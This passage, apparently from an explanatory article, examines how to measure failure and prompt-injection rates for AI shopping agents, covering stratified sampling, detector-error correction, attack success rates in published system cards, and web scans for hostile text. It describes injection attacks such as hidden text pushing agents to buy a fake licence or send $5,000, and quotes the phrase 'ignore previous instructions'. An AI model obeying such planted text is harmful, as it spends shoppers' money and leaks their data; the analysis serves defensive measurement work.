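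Related questions in an AI test provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was more than three times the one calculated by assuming the questions were independent. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as removing about nine-tenths of the questions. Similarly, running an agent five times on one shopping task provides less information about its failure rate than running it once on each of five tasks.

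Auditors can deal with repeat customers by checking only one purchase per user and giving heavy users' purchases more weight. Shared causes are harder to handle. If a big shop changes its page so that agents overlook the word "refurbished", hundreds of unrelated customers may get the wrong monitor in the same week. A sample that missed that shop would make the agents look much more reliable than they are, even after adjusting for repeat customers. The auditor needs to record the shop, the product page and the agent's version, and account for clustering by each of them when calculating the uncertainty.

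### Checking some purchases more often

Most of the purchases in a simple random sample are cheap, routine orders. In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides purchases into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The auditor can then check more of the purchases that matter most, such as expensive ones and *unattended* ones, which the agent completed without asking the user for approval.

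In an invented month an agent completes a million purchases, of which 50,000 cost over $1,000 or were unattended. The auditor can afford 10,000 checks and splits them equally:

| Group | Purchases | Checked | Failures found | Purchases each check represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 190 |
| Costly or unattended | 50,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 10 |

Adding up the failures gives 110 in 10,000, or 1.1%, which is far too high because the auditor deliberately oversampled risky purchases. To correct this, the auditor must weight each failure by the number of purchases its check represents. The 10 routine failures represent 1,900 failed purchases and the 100 risky ones represent 1,000, so the estimated rate is 2,900 in a million, or 0.29%.

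The equal split makes the estimate for risky purchases much more precise. Its interval runs from 1.6% to 2.4%, whereas a simple random sample of 10,000 would include only about 500 risky purchases and give an interval of roughly 0.8% to 3.2%. The overall rate becomes slightly less precise, with an interval of 0.17% to 0.41% instead of 0.18% to 0.40%. An auditor who cared only about the overall rate would use about 1,400 of the checks on risky purchases. Most users probably care more about expensive mistakes, so the equal split is worth the small loss of precision in the overall rate.

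Reweighting works only if every purchase had some chance of selection and the auditor knows what that chance was. Buyers who don't answer the auditor's questions complicate this. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, handle a similar problem in an East African health survey, where 19 of 244 pregnant participants refused an HIV test. They gave more weight to tested participants who resembled the refusers in age, education and two other respects. An auditor could do the same with order value and type of product, but this wouldn't help if buyers reply mainly because they are angry about the purchase.

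### When software does the checking

Asking buyers is slow, so a company will want software, probably another AI model, to read the agent's logs and flag likely failures. This software will also make mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of failed purchases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good purchases that it does not flag.

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.05%, and a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. Out of a million purchases, 500 are failures, and the detector flags 400 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,500 good purchases, or about 1,000. That makes about 1,400 flagged purchases, or 0.14% of the total, and only 29% of them are failures. A company that reported the flagged share as its failure rate would report almost three times the true rate, even though its detector classifies about 99.9% of purchases correctly.

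When failures are this rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. If a detector caught every failure but raised as many false alarms as before, only a third of its flags would be correct. Raising its specificity to 99.99% instead would make 80% of them correct. *The First Positive* (2022) gives a more extreme medical example, a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test gives one false positive per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of positive results are correct.

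If the company knows its detector's accuracy, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the true rate. The flagged share combines correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

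In the example, the corrected failure rate is (0.0014 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0004/0.799, or 0.05%, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for tests in which one AI model grades another's answers.

The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. The detector is then as likely to flag a good purchase as a bad one, and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is close to 1, small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the result.

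When failures are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity is the more likely problem. If the flagged share is still 0.14% but the true specificity is 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the corrected rate is 0.11%, more than double the original answer. If the true specificity is 99.85%, the formula gives a negative rate. Edwards and colleagues' HIV example has the same problem on a smaller scale. In their survey, 5.3% of rapid tests were positive. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from estimating specificity with only 32 uninfected people.

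Measuring the detector's specificity well enough may take at least as much work as the detector saves. Suppose reviewers run it on 30,000 purchases known to be good, and it wrongly flags 30. Chance variation in that count alone would leave the corrected failure rate at 0.05% plus or minus about 0.045 percentage points. Checking 30,000 random purchases by hand, without the detector, would give 0.05% plus or minus about 0.025 percentage points.

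It makes more sense to use the detector to divide purchases into flagged and unflagged groups. Reviewers could check all 1,400 flagged purchases and confirm the 400 real failures, then check a random 10,000 of the rest. If those 10,000 contained no failures, the upper limit by the rule of three would be about 300 more failures among the unflagged purchases, so the overall rate would be between 0.04% and 0.07%. One or two failures in the sample would raise the upper limit. This takes 11,400 checks, while a simple random sample would need about 192,000 to estimate the rate to within 20%.

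Human reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly marked one good purchase in 1,000 as a failure, a true failure rate of 0.05% would be measured as 0.15%. Having a second person check every purchase marked as a failure takes little work, because there are few of them.

### Rates that change

A failure rate applies to a particular agent during a particular period. Suppose an agent makes 900,000 purchases with a failure rate of 0.2%, and then its maker releases an update that raises the rate to 1%. After another 100,000 purchases, the pooled rate is 0.28%. The confidence interval around that figure would be very narrow, but a customer's next purchase would be more than three times as likely to fail as the pooled rate implies.

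Reporting each version separately solves this but leaves less data for each one. If the maker updates the agent every six weeks and its auditors check 2,000 purchases a week, they have 12,000 checks per version. That is enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.25% with 80% power. They would usually miss a rise to 0.15%, and they could not collect the 47,000 checks per version needed to confirm that the rate had halved. The failure rate can also change without an update, because shops redesign their pages and customers start using the agent for new things. A rate pooled across several agents also becomes outdated when a new one gains many users, as Muse did that autumn.

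Kalra and Paddock had the same difficulty with the human drivers in their comparison. They called human performance a "moving target" because American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Shopping agents change faster than cars, in weeks rather than decades.

Updating an agent can also change how accurately a detector identifies its failures. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Measuring a judge's accuracy on one model and applying it to another could even make the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. An updated agent is in effect a different model, so reviewers would have to measure the detector's accuracy again after each update.

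Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor compares each week's rate with a baseline and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in 26 weeks is about 74%, assuming the comparisons are independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes standard corrections for making many comparisons, but their stricter thresholds also make real changes harder to detect. Auditors could instead give older data less weight as it ages, but they would then have to guess how quickly the agent changes.

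Attackers make old rates even less reliable, because they respond to what the agent does. A criminal whose hidden text stops working will try another version, whereas a shop's confusing page doesn't become more confusing when an agent learns to read it. Once a version works, the criminal can copy it onto thousands of pages, so the resulting failures arrive together and are far from independent. Kaur similarly notes that the rate measured in a test depends on the attack procedure and the sampling as well as on the model. If 100,000 carefully checked purchases contained no injected actions, the rule of three would put the rate for that period below 0.003%, but an attacker who found a new method the next day could push it far higher within hours.

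## What attack success rates measure

Most published figures on prompt injection come from tests in which researchers attack an agent and measure the share of attacks that work, called the *attack success rate*. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic published rates of 0%, 2% and 91% for the same model, Claude Opus 5. The rates differ because the tests used different attackers, numbers of attempts and safeguards. A shopper can't use any of them directly to estimate how likely her agent is to obey a planted instruction.

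### How an attack test is built

Researchers start with a *scenario*, which is an ordinary task plus a place where the attacker can write. For a shopping agent, the task might be to find a 27-inch monitor under $250, and the attacker might control one customer review. The test usually runs on a copy of a shop, so nobody loses money.

The attacker also needs a goal, such as getting the agent to order from a particular seller or to reveal the shopper's address. Agents probably resist some goals better than others. A request to send card details to a stranger looks more suspicious than a note recommending another seller, which looks much like a normal review.

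Some tests run a fixed list of attacks once each. In *adaptive* tests, the attacker sees how the agent responds and tries again with a better attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document released with the model in July, describes limits of 200 attempts at each coding scenario for an automated attacker and 10 for attackers in the browser test.

The researchers then decide which of the safeguards around the model to leave on. Anthropic runs *probes* in many of its products to inspect what the agent reads and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. A setting called auto mode adds a second program that blocks dangerous actions. With these safeguards off, the test measures how well the model resists attacks by itself rather than how well the whole product does.

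Finally, someone or something has to judge whether the attack worked. In Anthropic's browser test, a program inside the simulated environment does this. The check works well when the attack leaves a clear trace, such as an order placed with the wrong seller, but success is harder to judge when the attacker only wants to influence a choice. An agent that buys the monitor recommended in a planted review might have bought it anyway, so researchers need to compare the agent's choices with and without the review, as they would for a sponsored listing.

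Anthropic selected its browser scenarios so that the agent always sees the attack. This makes sense in a test of resistance, since researchers can't learn whether an agent would resist an attack it never reads. But the resulting rate doesn't measure exposure, which is how often an agent encounters hostile text in ordinary use.

### What the rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. Most of their examples involve jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its maker's rules, but they intend their framework for other attack tests too.

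They treat an observed rate as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for a wider group of patients. What it estimates is a probability, α, that depends on three choices:

α = the probability that an attack meets the *success criterion*, for a goal drawn from a given *distribution of goals*, under given *conditions*

Together these make up the *threat model*. For a shopping agent, the success criterion might require a completed payment to the attacker or only a click on the attacker's link. The distribution of goals determines how much of the test concerns stolen addresses rather than unwanted warranties. The conditions include the number of attempts, what the attacker knows and which safeguards are on. Changing any of these changes α, even if the agent stays the same.

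Two attack success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one fails this condition, however large the trial. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each observed rate is a good measurement of the probability it estimates.

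In a well-known jailbreaking study, Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison much like the mismatched drug trial. The study reported that a new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established method on 31%. Its researchers generated one answer per request for the established method. For the new one, they generated 392 answers per request, eight at each of 49 model settings, and picked the most promising to judge. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from those two percentages.

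Chouldechova and colleagues then tried a very simple attack. They repeated each plain harmful request 50 times with the model's randomness turned up. One version of Meta's Llama 2 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, also counting any success in about 50 tries. The two studies used slightly different judges, so the five-point gap doesn't mean much.

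An attack success rate can be invalid because the attack goals in the test are not all real violations. The earlier study reported success rates above 80% for requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. A test of shopping agents could make the same mistake, for example by counting an agent as hijacked whenever it mentioned the attacker's product in a list of options.

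The judge can also distort a comparison between two agents, even if its overall accuracy is the same for both. Its sensitivity and specificity may differ from one agent to another, as Fiedler found with AI judges. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks really succeed half the time against each agent, and the judge is right about 80% of outcomes for both. The measured success rates are 60% for one agent and 46% for the other, because the judge makes more false alarms on the first and misses more real successes on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers report the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

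### How attempts change the figure

Shoppers and attackers care about different numbers. Suppose a criminal plants text on a product page and 1,000 shoppers' agents read it. Each agent faces one attempt, so its shopper mainly wants to know the success rate per attempt. The criminal has made 1,000 attempts and may be satisfied if a few work.

Attack success rates can rise sharply when attackers get more attempts. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a single strong attack from the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Anthropic tested the next model, Opus 4.6, as an agent that operates a computer's graphical interface. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

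These figures rise more slowly than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. At 4.7% per attempt, attackers would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The actual figure for 100 attempts is 63%, which suggests that attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. Neither an average over attempts nor a count of scenarios where an attack succeeded at least once shows this variation. It would be better to publish the success rate for each scenario.

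Anthropic now reports both counts for its browser test, which had 129 scenarios in July. Against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded, and 81 scenarios (63%) had at least one success in ten attempts. With auto mode on, 0.08% of attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. Someone could therefore make the same model look dangerous or safe on the same test by quoting either 63% or 0.08%, which is nearly 800 times lower.

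### One model under different rules

Opus 5 illustrates this even better, because Anthropic tested it again two months later and published the new results in its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The rows below are all for Opus 5 with *extended thinking*, in which the model reasons in text before it acts.

| Test | What counts | Safeguards against injection | Rate |
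|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, July | Attempts that succeed | Off | 3.70% |
| Browser, July | Scenarios broken within 10 attempts | Off | 8.5% |
| Browser, July | Scenarios broken within 10 attempts | Auto mode | 0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July | Success at 1 attempt | Off | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July | Success within 15 attempts | Off | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September | Success within 15 attempts | Off | 4.8% |
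| Coding, July | Attempts that succeed | Off | 0.56% |
| Coding, September, same attacker | Attempts that succeed | Off | 2.68% |
| Coding, September, stronger attacker | Attempts that succeed | Off | 90.93% |

Gray Swan's benchmark covers coding, tool use and operating a computer, and its attackers try to cause irreversible harm, including unintended financial transactions. Between July and September it grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic also began requiring outside testers to leave on its filters for cyberattacks and biology, and an older model may answer requests that these filters flag. The 4.8% therefore comes from testing a somewhat different system against somewhat different attacks, and does not show that Opus 5 became less secure over the summer.

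In the coding test, older models answered a large share of requests. Opus 4.8 produced 57% of the valid responses in the September run labelled "Opus 5". It had done much worse than Opus 5 in July, so its responses may explain much of the rise in the attack success rate from 0.56% to 2.68%.

The jump to 90.93% has a different cause. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios with the same 200 attempts, and it broke all 40. With probes on, the success rate per attempt rose from 0.39% to 18.21%.

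The stronger attacker also reversed a ranking. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the old attacker (2.68% against 9.26%), but Fable 5.1 looked safer against the new one (56.87% against 90.93%). The second comparison mostly reflects the use of a fallback model. Every successful attack on "Fable 5.1" in the stronger test involved an answer from the older model used as its fallback, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

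Labelling errors can also change the figures. The September card reports that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier runs as "without thinking" when the model had used thinking. In the computer-use test, the reported "without thinking" rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.39% in July to 3.57% in September, after the correction and the change to fallbacks. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the error, which a company that released only a headline score might not have had to disclose.

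### No successes in 129 scenarios

The most quoted result for Opus 5 is its 0% attack success rate in the browser test, measured with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the model nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. The result is impressive, particularly since the previous Opus model failed in 81 scenarios without safeguards. But without safeguards, Opus 5 still failed in 11 scenarios with extended thinking and 15 without it.

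Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for the test, always runs the probes, but auto mode is optional. Some users will therefore have probes on and auto mode off, a setup Anthropic left out of the comparison. The browser results also don't show how often auto mode interrupted legitimate tasks. An agent that refused to buy anything would have an attack success rate of zero on most shopping scenarios, so a test should report completed purchases alongside blocked attacks.

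By the rule of three, no successes in 129 scenarios puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 3/129, or 2.3%. Attackers made ten attempts at each scenario, but dividing by all 1,290 attempts to get 0.23% would be a mistake because attempts at the same scenario aren't independent. In the test without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that same chance, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about 40 scenarios, but they did so in only 11.

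The 2.3% limit applies, at best, to further scenarios that the same people might have built in the same way, with similar attacks and the same safeguards. The rule of three assumes a random sample from a larger population, but Anthropic's staff curated these scenarios. Nobody has a list of all the hostile pages on the web from which to draw 129 at random.

Attack success rates also depend on how the attackers prepared. According to the September card, red-teamers developed the attacks for the newer, 110-scenario version of the browser test against Claude Opus 4.7, then applied them to later models. With auto mode on, the attack success rate was zero for both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. An attacker who practised against those models with auto mode running might do better. The coding results show how much a better attacker can change the success rate, but they can't be used to estimate how much the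 browser figure would change.

### Comparing companies

Models from different companies are hard to compare because each company tends to report its own tests. OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol at 97.13% for robustness to planted instructions, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The remaining 2.87% is close to the 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but the two figures come from different tests, and the 2.0% allows an attacker 15 attempts.

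Gray Swan's benchmark runs the same attacks against several companies' models. In July, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ten times the rate for Anthropic's Opus 5. The test conditions differed here too, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. Any such safeguards should favour Anthropic's competitors, so Opus 5 is probably more resistant to these attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

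The way Gray Swan collected the attacks can also bias the results. It runs competitions in which people try to break particular models, then keeps the attacks that work on several of them. Models targeted in the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark because some of the attacks were made for them. Anthropic warned in July that, for this reason, the figures for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were not directly comparable, and in September it dropped the targeted models from its chart. The best remaining competitor was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

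A model can also appear immune to attack until someone builds a new test. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one on which attacks have worked against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in its claim, but if the claim is true, a buyer who checked any other known benchmark would have seen an attack success rate of zero.

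Companies also differ widely in how much they disclose. Early in 2026, VentureBeat described prompt injection as a measurable risk but reported that only one developer published numbers on it. It noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 had no figures showing how attack success grows as an attacker keeps trying. By June, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 included an internal test of injections through connected services, according to a later VentureBeat comparison. VentureBeat also found there that Meta had published no card for a closed model.

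Meta's Muse placed more than half of the agent orders that Forter saw in the last full week of November. When Gray Swan tested a Meta model called Muse Spark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. That result is useful, but it covers coding, computer and tool tasks, so it can't replace a test of the shopping product. Anthropic's cards don't give a separate rate for purchases either.

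The safest comparisons are between models in a single system card, since they usually face the same test in the same month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the new model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. A buyer can reasonably use that result to choose between those two models, but not to compare either with another company's agent or to estimate how often either would follow a planted instruction in a real shop.

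### Why security teams test the worst case

Security researchers have good reasons to run tests that are harsher than ordinary use, since attackers don't pick scenarios at random. In the 11 browser scenarios where any attack on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded, roughly four attempts in ten did. A criminal who found one of those weaknesses would use it repeatedly, so the overall average of 3.7% would be irrelevant to him. He also wouldn't have to pick his victims, because text on one public page can target every agent that reads it.

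An average over ordinary traffic could miss the danger. If few criminals are attacking shopping agents this month, the average agent will look safe whether or not its defences work. A worst-case test can find a weakness before a criminal does and give engineers a specific failure to fix. One successful attack is enough for that purpose. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism because it doesn't require a rate.

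Outside researchers keep providing such proofs. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026, four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Four days after that article, Anthropic published its result of zero in 129. Both findings can be true because a set of curated scenarios can't include every possible attack.

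Tests also need to get harder over time, because a fixed list of old attacks mostly shows that a company has fixed old problems. Anthropic retired Gray Swan's previous benchmark, which had stopped being informative because Claude models had reached or nearly reached the best possible score.

For these reasons, worst-case tests are a good guide to defence, but their results don't forecast how often real attacks will succeed. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive" because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly which system they face, and each failed attempt could get them noticed. They also need to make money, so an attack that counts as a success in a test because the agent did something embarrassing may be worthless to them.

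A worst-case test finds only the worst that a particular attacker managed in the time allowed. In July, the automated attacker's 0.56% success rate in coding would have made it look as if Opus 5 had nearly passed a demanding test, but by September a better attacker had reached 91%. A low score may therefore only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough, though a high one does prove that a weakness exists.

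A worst-case attack success rate could be far above or below the rate in ordinary use, and it can't rank two agents by how many customers they will harm. Suppose one agent follows planted instructions half the time it encounters them, but encounters them in only one task out of 10,000. Another follows them only 5% of the time but encounters them in one task out of 100, perhaps because it reads more reviews and visits more unfamiliar shops. Over the same number of tasks, the second agent would follow ten times as many planted instructions as the first, even though its attack success rate in a red-team test would be ten times lower.

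## How often agents meet hostile instructions while shopping

The number of shoppers an attack affects depends on how often shopping agents read the planted instruction. Several teams have counted hostile instructions on the web, but nobody has published how often shopping agents read them.

### From a test result to an incident rate

The argument that attack tests can't yield an incident rate has four premises:

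1. An incident rate describes real transactions.
2. Testers choose their attacks and don't sample them from real transactions.
3. An attack affects a real transaction only if the agent reads the hostile text, obeys it, and no safeguard or person stops the result.
4. How often shopping agents read hostile text is largely unknown.

If all four are true, even a perfectly accurate attack success rate can't be converted into an incident rate. But each is open to an objection.

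Criminals may change their methods, so a rate based on last month's transactions is a poor forecast. But predicting whether a shopper's next order will be safe still requires an estimate of how often agents will meet attacks on real orders next month.

Some researchers also test agents on attacks from live websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 prompts found on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report by the security company Zscaler, tested agents on a real scam page. Such tests are more realistic than invented attacks and improve the estimate of how often agents obey hostile instructions. They don't show how often agents encounter those instructions, because a random sample of hostile pages is as likely to include a page that agents never visit as one they visit a million times.

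The third premise can be written as a formula:

injected actions per purchase = E × C × S

E is the number of hostile instructions the agent reads per purchase, C is the share of those it obeys, and S is the share of obeyed instructions that nothing stops. These numbers may depend on one another. A criminal who finds wording that works will copy it to more pages, which raises E and C together. The formula still holds if C is measured on the instructions agents actually meet and S on the ones they obey, but values from tests with different attacks don't belong in it. Anthropic's probes cut its strongest coding attacker's success rate from 91% to 18%, so S was about 0.2 in that test, but S is unknown for an attack such as a fake discount in a product review.

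The success rate in an attack test can put a ceiling on how many orders go wrong, even if we don't know how often agents meet attacks. If attacks succeed 0.08% of the time and every order meets exactly one, no more than 0.08% of orders can go wrong. This assumes that no criminal is better than the tester's attacker, and Anthropic's coding results changed enormously when a better attacker was used. The ceiling is also not much use when the success rate is high, such as 91%. Scans of the web are more promising because they already give a rough idea of how often agents meet attacks.

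### Counting hostile text on the web

Khodayari and colleagues ran the largest scan for which the number of pages searched has been published. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. Many of these were tutorials or articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches in groups and, where necessary, one by one. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

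Those pages came from only 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of 24.8 million. In the full collection, which adds results from two other search services, two hosts account for 1,463 pages with instructions for AI systems to tell a story. The rate of 8 per million is therefore less certain than a count of 9,676 pages suggests. It could change a lot if a few sites added or removed such text.

Site operators planted 81% of the injections themselves. Another 18% were in material others posted on a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and about 2% were in user comments. Listings and comments matter most for shopping because they let outsiders write on pages the agent has good reason to trust.

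Google also searched Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. It looked for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each suspicious passage, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, advice to AI summarisers, attempts to promote a business, requests for AI to stay away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple it in a year. But Google published no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

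Even text addressed to AI agents is usually not an attack. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the security company Signals Corps scanned the headers of 217 million web responses. Headers are the technical information that a server sends along with a page. The company found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. It also checked the files in which 113,457 sites offer guidance to AI systems, and found two attempts.

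### Attacks that ask for money

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve live cases of hostile instructions, four of which aimed at unauthorised transactions. One tried to sign the user up for a paid plan, and another asked for a donation. A third used hidden text to push the agent into buying $45 running shoes, and the fourth told the agent to send $5,000 through PayPal.

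A month later, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reported ten cases that the security company Forcepoint had found by searching for typical phrases. Two aimed at payments, including the same $5,000 request.

Zscaler's scam page posed as documentation for a piece of programming software. Hidden text told agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence. The page showed human visitors the same payment options, so a careless programmer might have paid too. Zscaler traced the attacker to ten related sites. According to SC Media, these sites asked for small payments on pretexts such as settling a copyright dispute. One of the ten was the running-shoe site from Unit 42's list.

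Allowing for the overlaps, the three companies name about fifteen sites that ask agents for money. This shows that people are trying, but we can't calculate a rate from it because none of the companies says how many pages it checked. All three sell protection against such attacks and naturally picked striking examples. None of them documents an agent that paid outside a test. An entry in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says that the campaigns Zscaler found caused financial losses, but an AI system wrote that summary. Zscaler found only that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments larger than the ones the page requested, possibly from earlier scams.

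### What the scans miss and what they overcount

A phrase search finds only attacks that use the expected phrases. A fake review could say that every other monitor in the shop has been recalled and that assistants should pick this one, without using any of those phrases. Unit 42 found one scam page with 24 injection attempts, some of them encoded, split across several parts of the page or written with lookalike letters from other alphabets. Khodayari and colleagues' search also misses instructions inside images and many in languages other than English, and they call their count a lower bound.

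Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawling. A shopping agent may spend much of its time on such pages, reading order histories, personalised offers or messages from sellers. An attacker can also show a clean page to crawlers and a hostile one to shopping agents, so the archive would contain only the clean one.

Counts of hostile instructions can also overstate how many reach an agent. About 45% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were in headers, which an agent that views the page as a person does would never see. What reaches the model depends on how the agent's software reads a page. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants. The software that extracted the page's text dropped two of them, one in a code comment and one in an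 image description, and passed on the other four as ordinary text. The visible page gave a price of £52, but the hidden text contained an instruction to say that the service was free.

Nobody knows whether the omissions outweigh the overcounting. The bigger problem is that the scans count pages, but an agent's exposure depends on which pages it opens.

### How often models obey

To estimate C, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 hostile web pages, each in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. They checked every answer by hand and found that the models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

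How often models obeyed depended heavily on the format in which they received the page. With plain text stripped of the page's structure, small models obeyed 8% of the time and the groups of larger models 2.4% to 3.4% of the time. With a snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, compliance averaged 1.1%, probably because the structure helps models notice that the text was hidden. The lowest rates slightly overstate the models' resistance, because some models failed to produce a usable answer when they received the long raw version of a page.

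Commercial models that can't be downloaded followed the hostile instructions in 5 of 800 trials, or 0.6%. The 95% Wilson interval is about 0.3% to 1.5%, but the uncertainty is larger than that because the trials reused the same 100 prompts. In six trials across all the models, the model identified the attack and still followed the instructions.

An agent with a payment tool might follow hostile instructions less often than one that only summarises pages, or it might have more ways to go wrong. Zscaler gave its test agents a payment tool with no spending limit, and 4 of 26 models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bought the fake licence. The test used one well-made page, so the result doesn't mean that agents obey 15% of payment requests.

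Researchers can test on live pages instead. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes an 11-day trial in April, in which pages on a personal website carried invisible text asking AI visitors to contact a certain address and give their names. Of 48 outside requests, 11 followed part of the instruction and none followed all of it. The 11 included requests from the crawlers that OpenAI and Baidu use to collect web pages, which don't shop. The trial ended early because somebody reported the harmless text to the hosting company. A shop could put a similar instruction on its own product pages and compare the responses with the number of agent visits it recognised. This would measure only C, because the shop would be creating the exposure itself.

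### A worked example

Suppose an agent reads 30 pages for each purchase, including search results, product pages and reviews. This is a guess. Suppose also that hostile text is as common on those pages as in Common Crawl, with one instruction per hostile page:

30 × 8 per million = 240 hostile instructions read per million purchases

If the agent obeys 1% of them, which is close to the average for browser snapshots, the result is:

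240 × 0.01 = 2.4 injected responses per million purchases

An injected response here is anything the agent says or does because of the planted text. The calculation sets S to 1, which assumes that nothing stops any such response.

Agents placed about 22,000 American orders on Black Friday 2026, by the lower of the two earlier estimates. At these rates, they would have read about five hostile instructions, and there is a one in twenty chance that at least one agent would have obeyed. By the higher estimate of over 500,000 orders, they would have read about 120 and obeyed about one.

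These numbers are reassuring, but they depend on agents meeting hostile text at the average rate for the web. Agents might meet it less often, because Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular domains, or more often, because shopping sites had elevated rates even among popular domains.

### If attackers choose the pages

A criminal who wants to reach shopping agents can post his text where they are likely to read it, rather than spreading it evenly over the web. Suppose he posts one hostile review under a popular monitor, and agents open that page in one out of twenty monitor purchases. Over a million such purchases, agents read his review 50,000 times. If they comply 1% of the time, they follow his instructions 500 times, about 200 times as often as in the example above. A scan of 1.2 billion pages would still count his review as only one hostile page.

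The scam page that Zscaler found was full of keywords meant to push it to the top of search results, so that agents looking for that piece of software would find it. An agent that trusts search rankings can therefore encounter hostile pages often, even if such pages are very rare.

The table shows how the number of injected responses per million purchases changes with the share of hostile pages and the compliance rate. The other assumptions stay the same, including that nothing stops the response.

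| Share of pages read that carry hostile text | Instructions read per million purchases | Responses at 0.6% compliance | At 1% | At 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
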